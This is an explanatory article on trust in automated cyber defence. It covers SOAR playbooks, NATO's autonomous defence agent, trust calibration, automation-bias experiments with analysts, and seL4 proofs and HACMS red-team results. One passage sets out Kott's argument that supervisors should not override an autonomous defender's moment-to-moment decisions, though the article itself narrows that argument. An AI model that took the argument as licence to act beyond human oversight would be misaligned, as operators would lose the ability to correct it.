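# Trust in automated cyber defence and the use of formal methods to justify it

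## Automated cyber defence and what it means to trust it

Automated cyber defence is the use of software that responds to attacks on a computer system without waiting for a person to approve each response. The software, or *automated defender*, may block network traffic, disconnect an infected machine from others, restore damaged files or install a repair. The *operator*, meaning the person or team answerable for the system, decides beforehand what the defender may do and can overrule it afterwards. The operator needs grounds for that decision, because a defender that acts on a false alarm can take a payroll server offline just as an intruder could, and one that waits for permission may act too late to prevent data theft. Tests, records of past behaviour and studies of operators provide some of these grounds. So do formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating what a system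 must do and establishing whether it complies.

### From firewall rules to language-model agents

The simplest automated defenders follow fixed rules. A firewall compares network traffic with a list of conditions and drops whatever the list forbids. A *playbook* is a longer fixed sequence of actions, written by people, that runs when a particular alert fires. For a suspected stolen password, it might revoke the account's credentials, close its open sessions and notify an analyst. Platforms that run playbooks are called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms. Many take their alerts from a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which collects logs and searches them for unusual activity. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) lists quarantining systems, blocking traffic and revoking credentials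 among the responses that a SOAR platform can automate.

A *learned policy* is a rule for choosing actions that is produced by training, and it is usually a neural network. Its designers typically supply a simulated computer network and a way of scoring results, and training adjusts the policy until its choices score well. Nobody writes down the conditions under which it will isolate a machine. A language-model agent uses the same kind of model as a chatbot to read alerts and logs as text and choose among the tools its operator has connected. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the software firm Dariel, points out in IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026) that firewalls and playbooks have acted on their own for years. He says generative AI differs because it can consider the circumstances of an alert, gather evidence from several tools and choose a fitting response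 from those available.

*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a NATO workshop held in Prague, places such systems on a scale from preprogrammed agents, which answer specified stimuli with preset actions, to systems that plan and learn. A system's place on the scale affects what evidence an operator can get about it. An engineer can read a firewall's rules line by line, though a few thousand of them may interact in ways that no reader will spot. The engineer can learn almost nothing about a neural network by reading the numbers inside it.

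Much the same actions recur all along the scale, but mistakes with them vary considerably in the harm they do. Blocking an internet address that turns out to belong to a supplier stops orders until someone lifts the block, which takes a minute once someone notices. Isolating a laptop disrupts one employee's work for an afternoon, whereas isolating the server that checks everybody's password stops the whole firm from working. Restoring a machine to its last good state discards any legitimate work done since the backup, and reversing the decision does not bring that work back. A patch, a change to software that closes a weakness, can break a program that relied on the old behaviour, and the fault may not surface for weeks. The workshop's list of possible actions extends to shutting down a whole computer and destroying data.

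Attackers can also exploit automated actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that, without adequate safeguards, these actions can introduce new attack paths. For instance, an intruder who learns which signals trigger isolation can forge them to make the defender disrupt its own systems.

### Why approval of every step is often too slow

Slankamenac estimates that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. Software can shorten this step, but much of the delay returns if the response then has to wait for a person to approve it. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising a joint report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Alan Turing Institute, says that a cyber defence loses its speed advantage as soon as it requires human approval. In *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated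 Cyber Response*, Booker and Musman (2020) add that analysts are often overloaded with noisy alerts and unsure how a response will affect the organisation's work, and that some hurried responses turn out worse than the attack.

A detailed design for a defender that works without approval came out of a NATO research group between 2016 and 2020. Alexander Kott, one of its leaders, describes the result, the autonomous intelligent cyber-defence agent or AICA. The agent lives on the machine it protects, and his standing example is a vehicle whose onboard computers malware has entered. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, divides its work into five functions:

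1. *Sensing and world state identification.* The agent collects data about its surroundings and itself, and compares them with patterns it knows. A match with a problematic pattern, such as a compromise, triggers planning.
2. *Planning and action selection.* A planner proposes one or more responses. A selector checks them against the agent's goals and constraints, trims the parts that do not fit, and adds preparatory or precautionary steps.
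3. *Collaboration and negotiation.* Where it can communicate safely, the agent exchanges information with other agents or a command centre and settles a joint conclusion.
4. *Action execution.* The agent carries out the steps in order. It monitors whether each step finished and also what the step did to the system, and it adjusts the plan if either goes wrong.
5. *Learning and knowledge improvement.* The agent compares results with goals and updates what it knows.

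This is a template for builders, and Kott expects actual implementations to differ dramatically from it. The prototype he mentions had shown only that it could respond to an indicated attack with a defensive action.

Kott argues that the agent must be autonomous because experts are scarce and no vehicle will carry one. Sophisticated malware may also cut or fake the link to a remote team as one of its first acts, and the response may have to come within seconds or less. He also argues against letting a person intervene even when the link works. If a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car, a passenger who grabs the wheel will probably do worse than the car, because the passenger is out of practice at driving. A person's odds are even poorer in cyber defence, because the volume and pace of network events were not designed for human senses.

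The analogy fits the vehicle better than an office network. It depends on the agent judging the situation at least as well as the person, which is doubtful for some judgements. An analyst may know, for example, that tonight's odd traffic is the annual audit. An isolation order is also unlike a swerve, because it takes a moment to give and then lasts until someone reverses it. The NATO workshop had taken a less absolute position. In one decision procedure it proposed, an agent without an acceptable option turns to a human operator if it has a link and enough time. Otherwise it computes further and finally resorts to a preset fail-safe.

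In Kott's account, people still choose the agent's goals, training data and test cases, and they can change its goals and constraints while it is running. Slankamenac, writing about ordinary businesses, would similarly rather people spent their judgement on setting policy and thresholds and on approving the few important decisions. With this division of labour, autonomy is compatible with the position of the Canadian, British, New Zealand and Australian cyber security centres, which state in NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) that human oversight remains essential. People who set a defender's policy are still overseeing it, provided they have reason to believe that it will follow the policy.

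### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Whether an operator should let an automated defender act is a question about trust, a word with several everyday meanings. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) draws the distinctions that most later work uses. It defines *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as switching the automation on and leaving it on. Reliance does not always match trust, since an operator may trust a tool but have no time to engage it, and an overworked team may rely on a tool it thinks poorly of. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system itself and consists in how capable it really is. A proof or a test gives the operator a reason to bring their trust closer to the system's trustworthiness, but does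 not change the software.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the automation's capability. Too much trust leads to *misuse*, relying on automation that is not reliable enough, and too little leads to *disuse*, rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and disuse with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of both problems in security teams. It says that a team may come to depend on a platform's alerts while the platform is missing real incidents, and that an expensive SOAR may sit unused because staff are sceptical of it. The next section covers experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily.

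Calibration also has to be specific. In Lee and See's terms, trust has high functional specificity when it matches the capability of each function separately, and high temporal specificity when it reflects changes from one moment or situation to the next. An operator might have good reasons to let a product block known malicious addresses but none to let it apply patches, so a single judgement of the whole product would be wrong about one of those functions.

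Lee and See identify three kinds of information on which trust can rest. *Performance* is what the automation does and has done, especially how reliably. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. A year's log of correct isolations is evidence of performance, while a proof that the isolation code can never affect a certain server is evidence about process. If a hospital runs playbooks written for an office, that use may fall outside what the designers intended, even if the evidence on performance and process is good. Lee and See report that trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be fragile.

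Booker and Musman claim purpose, process and performance as grounds for trusting their own automated planner, which searches a simulation of the network for the response with the best expected result. Users state their purposes by telling the planner what the organisation's mission is and how serious each kind of loss would be. For process, users can inspect and set several of the factors that drive the search. For performance, Booker and Musman argue that the planner's competence and reliability are well characterised because its actions follow from decision theory. But this is another argument about process, because the actions could follow from decision theory even if the simulation were poor, and only a record of results would reveal that.

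### A rule for acting without approval

Kott holds that the risk of an agent harming a friendly computer must be balanced against the losses that might follow if it does nothing. A little arithmetic makes the balance explicit. Suppose an alert has fired, and the choice is between acting now and holding the action until a person has reviewed it. Let *q* be the probability that the alert is true, *D* the damage that acting now prevents, and *C* the cost of the action if it proves needless. Holding back costs *D* when the alert is true, so the expected loss from waiting is *qD*. Acting costs *C* when the alert is false, so the expected loss from haste is (1 − *q*)*C*. The defender should act without approval when

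*qD* > (1 − *q*)*C*,

which is the same as saying that *q* must exceed *C*/(*C* + *D*). What the action costs when the alert is true drops out, because the reviewer would have ordered the same action a little later.

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* = 0.2, so that four alerts in five are false, and that *D* = 100,000 and *C* = 10,000 in any currency. Waiting has an expected cost of 20,000 and acting one of 8,000, so the defender should act, even though it will usually be wrong. If *C* were 50,000, the expected cost of acting would be 40,000 and the defender should wait.

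*D* is easy to overstate. It includes only the extra damage done while the reviewer is deciding, so if review takes five minutes and the intruder needs a day to do further damage, *D* is close to zero even for a serious attack. It also depends on the action working. In one of Booker and Musman's simulated cases, restoring a server removed the attacker, who could then attack it again, whereas disabling the stolen account ended the attack.

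People misjudge *q* as well. Parasuraman and Riley, in the 1997 review from which Lee and See take the terms misuse and disuse, trace much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rarely the condition they want to detect occurs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events, and that one event in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 events it will flag 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless events, so *q* is 99/1,098, or about 9.0 per cent. This is just below the 9.1 per cent that the rule requires for even the less disruptive of the two actions above.

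Slankamenac suggests that a business might accept having to reverse one or two per cent of automated actions by hand, which implies much better odds. This figure is a tolerance rather than a measurement, but if an operator achieved it, *q* would be at least 0.98, and acting would be worthwhile as long as a needless action did less than 49 times the harm that a justified one prevented.

Real incidents are sequences of such choices, but the rule treats each one separately. Booker and Musman worked out the sequences for a toy network of four machines. Their defender earns 10 points for each step without a compromised target and loses 800 if the attacker reaches one. It also loses 30 points for resetting one intermediate machine and 50 for resetting everything. If this were a single choice and a reset were certain to work, the rule would justify resetting one machine on any alert more than about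 4 per cent likely to be true. The best policy over time is much more complicated, because the sensors err and the attacker may lie idle, and some versions of this small problem had solutions with over 100,000 decision points. The rule is still useful for sorting evidence, since anything an operator learns about a defender has to bear on *q*, *D* or *C*.

Detector trials and reviews of past alerts bear on *q*. Measurements of how fast intruders move, and simulations that compare prompt with delayed responses, bear on *D*. Evidence that an action stays within bounds, or that someone can undo it quickly, bears on *C*. Any of the three can change the decision. In the second example above, where *C* was 50,000, a further sensor that raised *q* to 0.4 would make acting the better choice. If an outage of the payroll server accounted for 40,000 of that cost, a proof that the isolation can never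 reach the server would also do so, without changing *q*. Slankamenac's principle of automating according to consequence also concerns *C*, as does the British cyber security centre's view that such agents suit low-risk tasks.

### The vocabulary of formal methods

The NATO workshop identified three ways to limit the errors of autonomous agents: proving the scope of their behaviour, testing them until the results give informal guarantees, and running several at once and taking a majority vote. A small invented example is enough to introduce the terms used in proof.

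A company runs a copy of an automated defender on each of its two login servers, A and B, and requires that the defender never isolate both at once. Stated precisely, this requirement is a *specification*. It is also a *safety property*, because it requires that something bad never happen. The engineers then write a *model*, a simplified mathematical description of the system. In the model, each server is either online or isolated, alerts can arrive at any moment, and each copy of the defender checks that the other server is online before isolating its own.

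The model contains a fault that testers would never see if they sent one alert at a time. When alerts arrive on servers A and B together, each copy can check the other server and find it online before either copy isolates its own server. This is a *counterexample*, a sequence of steps that the model permits and that ends in a violation.

Suppose the engineers add a token that only one copy can hold at a time, and require a copy to hold it from the check until the isolation is complete. They can then give a *proof*, an argument that covers every sequence of steps possible in the model, however long. At the start, neither server is isolated. A copy isolates its server only after finding the other one online, and the other copy cannot isolate anything in the meantime because it lacks the token. So if at most one server is isolated before a step, at most one is isolated after it, and the two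 servers are never both isolated after any number of steps.

Establishing this is *verification*, which means checking that the system meets its specification. *Validation* means checking that the specification is the right one. Suppose the defender correctly isolates A, and an hour later a technician switches B off for maintenance. The proof still holds, because the defender has not isolated both servers, but nobody in the company can log in. The company needed at least one login server to stay reachable, whoever or whatever took the other one away, and seeing the difference required knowing about the maintenance schedule. Even the corrected specification would bear only on *C*. A defender that isolated a healthy server every night on a false alert would still satisfy it, as long as it always left the other one running.

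## What experiments show about operators who rely on automation

An operator who accepts a proof like the one about the two login servers still has to decide how closely to watch the defender and when to overrule it. Experiments with automated aids show that people sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of commission and errors of omission, and attributes both to automation bias. *Complacency* is the related habit of checking a system too little because it usually works. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) warn in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* that more automation raises the risk of both bias and complacency in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's alerts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the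 bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, so findings from cockpits or hospitals may not carry over to a SOC.

### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the parts they know how to specify and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People do both badly. They can't stay alert for long in front of a display that rarely changes. When they take over, they are out of practice because the machine has been doing the routine work. They also lack *situation awareness*, a grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, because they were not controlling the process when the trouble began. Later writers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Yet the cases the machine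 can't handle tend to be unusual ones, which need more skill than routine work does.

A SOC could easily end up in this position. If an automated defender closes 95 of every 100 alerts, the five it passes on will be the ambiguous ones. A new analyst will have to judge them without having handled the easy 95, from which earlier analysts learned what normal traffic on that network looks like.

Experiments on security tasks provide little evidence about this slow loss of skill. Three of those described below report how many decisions each participant made, and the range was 16 to 40, which is too few for any skill to fade. *Trusting the Tool* mentions a result from office work that gives Bainbridge's argument some support. People with fluent help from a language model felt they understood the material well but learned the least.

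### A randomised trial with phishing emails

The best evidence on automation bias in security analysts comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which reports a trial Microsoft ran on its own product, an AI agent that sorts emails reported by staff as possible phishing. Bono recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company, randomly assigned them to three groups, and asked each analyst to judge whether 25 real emails were malicious. The 52 controls saw the emails in random order and were told nothing about AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's flagged emails first, along with its verdict on every email and a short justification they could choose to read. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

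The agent had made no mistakes on the sample, so Bono added some. He changed its verdict on some malicious emails to "not malicious", with a justification that would have suited a harmless email of the same type, and he also created false alarms. Each analyst's queue contained one wrongly cleared email and one wrongly flagged one, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly. The agent therefore caught four of the five malicious emails, and four of its five flags were correct. Bono says this is close to its record on large samples. He told the second group that about 80 per cent of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

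The table gives the share of wrong answers for each kind of email. The last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent had no effect.

| Email and agent's verdict | Shown the verdict | Controls | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
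| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict were almost three times as likely to miss it as the controls, who worked alone. Their trust in the agent may still have been justified, because Bono had told them that its clearances were right 95 per cent of the time, and the controls misjudged more than a third of the harmless emails. The table implies that analysts made an average of 3.1 mistakes on the 20 cleared emails in a queue when they saw the verdicts, and 6.8 when they didn't. Those who saw the verdicts raised about four fewer false alarms per queue but missed 0.29 more attacks. Their results were worse overall only if a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible when one stolen password can let an intruder in.

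The order of the emails may also explain part of the difference. The second group saw the wrongly cleared email somewhere in a long run of harmless ones, which could have made them less attentive even without a verdict. Bono's third group saw the emails in the same order, so a comparison with it would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but his breakdown of mistakes compares only the other two groups.

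Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, noting that those with the agent spent 53 per cent more time on each malicious email. The trial gives no sign of rubber-stamping, although with groups of this size it could have missed a moderate effect. All of these are measures of reliance, since Bono recorded what analysts did and did not ask how far they trusted the agent. Stated trust has some bearing on behaviour. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment on national-security decisions, found a significant relationship between people's trust in AI and how often they switched their answers after receiving advice. But a relationship across a group does not mean that a questionnaire can replace observing what people do.

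### False alarms and predictable errors

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event, so most alarms are false. Operators then trust the system less and respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf phenomenon.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how the rate of false alarms affected participants' ability to judge whether simulated alarms from an intrusion detection system were real. Half of the alarms were false for one group and 86 per cent for the other. The second group's median precision (the share of alarms judged real that were real) was 47 per cent lower, and its members worked 40 per cent more slowly. Sensitivity (the share of real alarms that participants recognised)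 did not differ significantly between the groups.

The fall in precision does not by itself show that analysts changed their behaviour, because precision falls as the share of false alarms rises, even if analysts work in the same way. An analyst who confirms 80 per cent of real alarms and mistakenly confirms 30 per cent of false ones will have a precision of 73 per cent if half the alarms are false, but only 30 per cent if 86 per cent are false. The slower work is better evidence that false alarms changed what people did, because it is harder to explain by arithmetic.

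A system that fails in a regular way can avoid this loss of trust. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) had 80 people search a hidden grid for odd circles alongside a software searcher. Depending on its colour, the searcher reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the odd circles it crossed. It swept the grid row by row, wandered at random or went straight from one target to the next, which looked like wandering to an onlooker. After each of 63 trials, participants rated the searcher's reliability and how far they trusted it. Dekarske and colleagues report from an earlier analysis that trust rose with the searcher's capability and with how easy its strategy was to follow.

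This is partly reasonable, because anyone who knows that a searcher always reports a fifth of what it crosses can multiply its count by five. It becomes a problem when people notice that the searcher is consistent but not that it undercounts. An automated defender might block every crude scan of the network within a second but always miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. Its operator would see a long run of correct blocks and no alerts for the missed intrusions. Participants in the grid search learned the true number of odd circles after every trial, whereas a security team may not learn of a missed intrusion for months.

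Early experience with a tool may also affect how much operators rely on it. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed people sorting alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. They report that people who saw misleading recommendations early kept checking and overriding the tool after it had improved, while others gradually came to accept nearly all its recommendations. This evidence is weak because they do not report the number of participants or any effect sizes. Everyone also saw the same alerts in the same order, so early errors alone cannot explain why participants responded differently.

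### Explanations, confidence scores and dashboards

Designers often hope to prevent both kinds of mistake by having the system explain its decisions. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) describes work by British defence researchers who expect explanations to increase users' satisfaction, confidence and acceptance of autonomous decisions, but it reports no measurements of reliance. Greater acceptance is an improvement only when the decisions are right. An explanation that made users accept every decision would increase acceptance but worsen the calibration of their trust.

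The same ambiguity affects the most directly relevant experiment. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explanation. Rajhans works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style:

- Confidence displays showed how sure the tool was, for example as a bar.
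- Written rationales justified the recommendation in two or three sentences.
- Counterfactual explanations said what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats.
- The hybrid style showed a confidence bar and a rationale that users could open.

Accuracy was 65 per cent with confidence displays, 71 with written rationales, 78 with counterfactuals and 82 with the hybrid. Average trust scores rose in the same order, from 54 to 78 out of 100.

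The scores that Rajhans calls "trust calibration" come from a questionnaire on which a higher number means only that participants trusted the tool more. Whether the trust was deserved depends on how often the tool was right, which the paper does not report. If it was right nine times in ten, participants could have improved their accuracy just by agreeing with it more often. The share of judgements that people changed after reading the explanation rose from 12 to 23 per cent, but that share includes changes from right to wrong. Every condition had some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show that having one is better than having none. Counting mistakes separately for right and wrong advice, as Bono does, would have resolved most of these problems.

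Bono's trial gives some reason for caution about explanations. The analysts who missed 46 per cent of the wrongly cleared emails had access to a justification for each verdict. Bono had made sure that the justifications did not obviously conflict with the emails, so reading them would not have exposed the errors. *Trusting the Tool* cites findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the system's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. By this standard, "the address is on a known-threat list" is a useful explanation because an analyst can look at the list, while "the content is consistent with legitimate marketing" is a poor one because checking it means judging the email again. The same source reports that asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance.

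Confidence scores are useful only if they are accurate. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which a confidence display helped people when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy and hurt them when it did not. Wording can have a similar effect. Malamas and Koutras say that their participants accepted recommendations more readily when the tool phrased them assertively, even when alert quality was the same.

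Showing operators more data is not a sure remedy either. In an experiment by Aref and colleagues, 80 online workers from software and IT firms each played 40 rounds of a defence game. In each round they chose one of six points in a simulated cloud network to protect, while a learning attacker chose one to hit. Half of the players also saw forecasts of how the attack was likely to move. Those who saw the forecasts protected slightly more data in the last ten rounds, but the difference was only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance could easily have produced it (*p* = 0.29). The experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, and players chose which version to join, so a modest benefit remains possible.

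Other claims about dashboards and assistants have less evidence behind them. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, say that a language-model assistant in a simulated SOC reduced analysts' workload and improved their trust-based decisions, but they present the simulation as an illustration of their framework. Such a claim is weak evidence of whether analysts' trust was well calibrated unless it comes with a comparison of what they did when the assistant was right and when it was wrong. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) also reports that few empirical studies have examined how trust signals affect analysts' decisions.

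### Whether a supervisor improves a fast defender's decisions

If people follow wrong verdicts and distrust right ones, a supervisor who can overrule an automated defender may do more harm than good. Kott argues this by comparing the supervisor to a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car. Intervening helps only if the person is more likely to be right than the agent, and Kott doubts that an out-of-practice supervisor will be. The supervisor should therefore leave the agent's moment-to-moment decisions alone, observe its behaviour over many events, and make deliberate changes to its goals, criteria and constraints.

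Bainbridge had instead concluded from the same loss of skill that designers should keep operators capable of taking over, for example by giving them manual control for a short period in each shift. This is practical in a chemical plant but less so where the response has to come within a second. A security team could still have its analysts work through a sample of alerts unaided.

Kott cites no experiment in support, but Bono's figures allow a rough test. By construction, the agent alone makes two mistakes in each queue of 25 emails. The table implies that analysts who saw its verdicts made 4.1 on average and that controls made 8.0. The analysts corrected some of the agent's errors but overturned a larger number of its correct verdicts. This fits a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). As Aref and colleagues summarise it, the review found that people and AI together do not on average outperform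 the better of the two, and that this is mainly true of decision tasks.

The results look different if the errors that matter are missed attacks. Out of 100 malicious emails, the agent would flag 80. Analysts who reviewed only the flagged emails would confirm 88 per cent of them, so about 70 attacks would be caught. If they also read the emails the agent had cleared, they would catch about 11 of the 20 it had missed, for a total of about 81, but would wrongly flag 14 per cent of the harmless emails it had cleared. Bono recommends letting the agent close whatever it clears, because analysts usually agree with it. This is sensible if the agent misses almost nothing, as in his original sample. At the error rate he simulated, it would save the analysts' time but leave those 11 malicious emails undetected.

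In Bono's trial, the analysts judged the same emails as the agent and did not work for the company that had received them. Supervisors in a real SOC often know things that the software does not. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, found that triage depended strongly on local practice and that analysts drew on knowledge of their own organisation to make final decisions. The assistant was therefore designed to gather evidence and draft reports, while analysts made the decisions. The study supports the objection that an analyst may know that tonight's odd traffic comes from the annual audit, but it did not test how much such knowledge improves decisions.

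In Aref and colleagues' game, people played without machine advice, and two automated defenders played against the same attacker. The automated defenders protected more data than the people in rounds 11 to 20 and slightly less in the last ten rounds, by which time the attacker had mostly stopped acting at random. The gaps were small, and Aref and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive because the people and the simulations were not arms of one randomised experiment. The players also did the automation's job instead of supervising it, and they made one choice per round, whereas Kott has in mind a stream of events.

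*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that people under time pressure relied more on automation in some experiments and less in others. Hurried supervisors might therefore approve whatever the system proposes, or they might override correct actions, which is the outcome Kott fears.

Kott allows two exceptions: a well-equipped remote centre may be more capable than the agent, and outside intervention becomes necessary if malware overcomes the agent. The second is Bainbridge's hard case, in which people step in only after the automation has failed, so their average performance on ordinary alerts is a poor guide to their value. The evidence as a whole supports a narrower rule than Kott's. A supervisor who has only the information the defender has, and is less accurate, will probably worsen its individual decisions, but one who has other information, or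 good reason to think the defender has met a situation it was not built for, may improve them.

### Showing operators a proof

An operator who supervises through goals and constraints, as Kott recommends, depends more on evidence gathered in advance, such as proof. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, surveys research on trust in autonomous systems and counts verification, certification and explanations as *assurances*, meaning properties or behaviours of a system that raise or lower a user's trust. He points out that the designers of many assurances have treated trust informally, so it is unclear how well these assurances work in practice.

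None of the experiments described here showed operators a proof or a verification result and measured how their reliance changed, so the effect of proofs on reliance remains an open question. The closest is *Trusting the Tool*, which studies whether language models that look for weaknesses in software rely too much on the assurances of a static-analysis tool, a program that examines code without running it. Its subjects are models, so the results may not apply to people.

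In Bono's trial, analysts scrutinised emails less when the agent had cleared them. A "formally verified" label might similarly lead operators to scrutinise everything the defender does less. An experiment could test this by having two groups supervise the same defender and showing only one group a proof that the defender can never isolate both login servers at once. Some of the isolations the defender proposes would respond to false alerts, which the proof does not rule out. If the group shown the proof were well calibrated, it would spend less time than the other group checking that a login server remained online, but just as much time checking the alerts. If it spent less time on both, the proof would have raised its trust in a part of the defender that nobody had verified.

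## Proofs about a defender's software and the changes it makes

An intruder might take over an automated defender, or the defender might block a service that the business needs or break a program while patching it. Engineers can try to prove that these failures can't happen by reasoning about the platform the defender runs on, the configuration change it proposes and the code it has written, respectively.

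### The platform the defender runs on

A defender has to read data that attackers write, such as log entries, emails and network packets. *HACMS*, a case study by the American defence research agency DARPA, attributes a significant fraction of successful attacks to faulty parsers, the routines that turn outside input into data a program can use. An attacker who took control of a defender through a faulty parser would gain all its permissions, which might include disconnecting any machine in the company.

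Engineers can limit the damage by dividing the defender into components and preventing a captured component from reaching the others. The operating system's *kernel*, the part with full control of the hardware, enforces this division, so a bug in the kernel can undo it. seL4 is a very small kernel, with about 10,000 lines of C code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* sets out the main properties that its developers have proved:

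- *Functional correctness* means that the C code does what the kernel's specification describes and nothing else.
- *Binary correctness* means that the machine code on the processor does the same. Heiser (2026) explains that engineers would otherwise have to trust the compiler, a program of hundreds of thousands of lines that may interpret the C language differently from the proof.
- *Security* means that the kernel stops an application from changing data without authorisation, interfering with other applications' access to resources, or learning information it has no right to.

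A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a *capability*, which combines a reference to the object with a set of rights over it. Suppose a defender has a *reader*, which parses incoming logs, and an *actor*, which chooses responses and holds the password to the firewall. Apart from access to its own memory, the reader has only the right to send messages to the actor.

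*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains three theorems that limit what an attacker could do after capturing the reader. *Authority confinement* guarantees that the reader never gains more rights than the system's access policy gives it. *Integrity* guarantees that the reader can change only its own data, the actor's message buffer and the state of the actor's thread (roughly, whether the actor is waiting for a message). *Confidentiality* guarantees that the reader cannot read the password, although it does not cover secrets leaked through the timing of operations. The attacker can still send the actor a false report, because the reader's job is to send reports.

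The theorems apply only if engineers configure the system correctly. If they gave the reader write access to the actor's memory, the kernel would let the reader write to it. Such a system can contain tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, too many to configure reliably by hand, so the developers built a tool that generates the configuration from a description of the components and their connections. The tool also produces a proof that the configuration matches the description.

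The seL4 Foundation, which promotes the kernel and keeps its own record of defects, says that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the developers finished that proof in 2009. Over the same years, people did find defects in unverified versions of the kernel and in unverified parts of the verified versions, such as the code that starts the machine. One flaw, described in the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, affected verified versions because it lay in a step that the proofs assume to be correct. The proofs also vary by processor. Proofcraft, a verification company, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in 2026.

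### The HACMS red-team exercises

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested this kind of isolation against professional attackers. Its air team worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. This setting resembles Kott's example of a defender aboard a vehicle.

In the exercises described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), a red team of penetration testers first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with access to the documentation and source code. They took over the quadcopter in flight by making it ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and then sending their own commands. According to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, the team compromised the helicopter's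 software in less than an hour. The researchers then rebuilt the vehicles' software in three 18-month phases, with a new assessment after each.

| Phase | Main changes | Attackers' starting point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most of the quadcopter's code rewritten in a memory-safe language; unauthenticated messages dropped | Radio link and full source code | No way in after six weeks |
| 2 | seL4 on the computer that handles communications, with camera software in a separate Linux partition | As before, plus administrator rights inside the Linux partition | Camera software destroyed; no escape from the partition |
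| 3 | More of the helicopter's code replaced; a verified limit on where it can fly | Malware on a maintenance device and in the camera software | Helicopter stayed inside its permitted area |

The second phase resembles the case of the captured reader. The red team could run any code in the partition that held the camera software, and it attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying. The camera software stopped working, but the flight controls kept working. In 2017 the researchers were confident enough to repeat this kind of attack on the helicopter while people were on board.

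These results are strong evidence for the changes as a whole, but they do not show how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands, so encryption alone would have stopped one of the first attacks. The programming language chosen for the rewrite also removed many memory errors. The second phase gives the best evidence about the kernel, because the attackers began inside the system and seL4's isolation was the main thing containing them.

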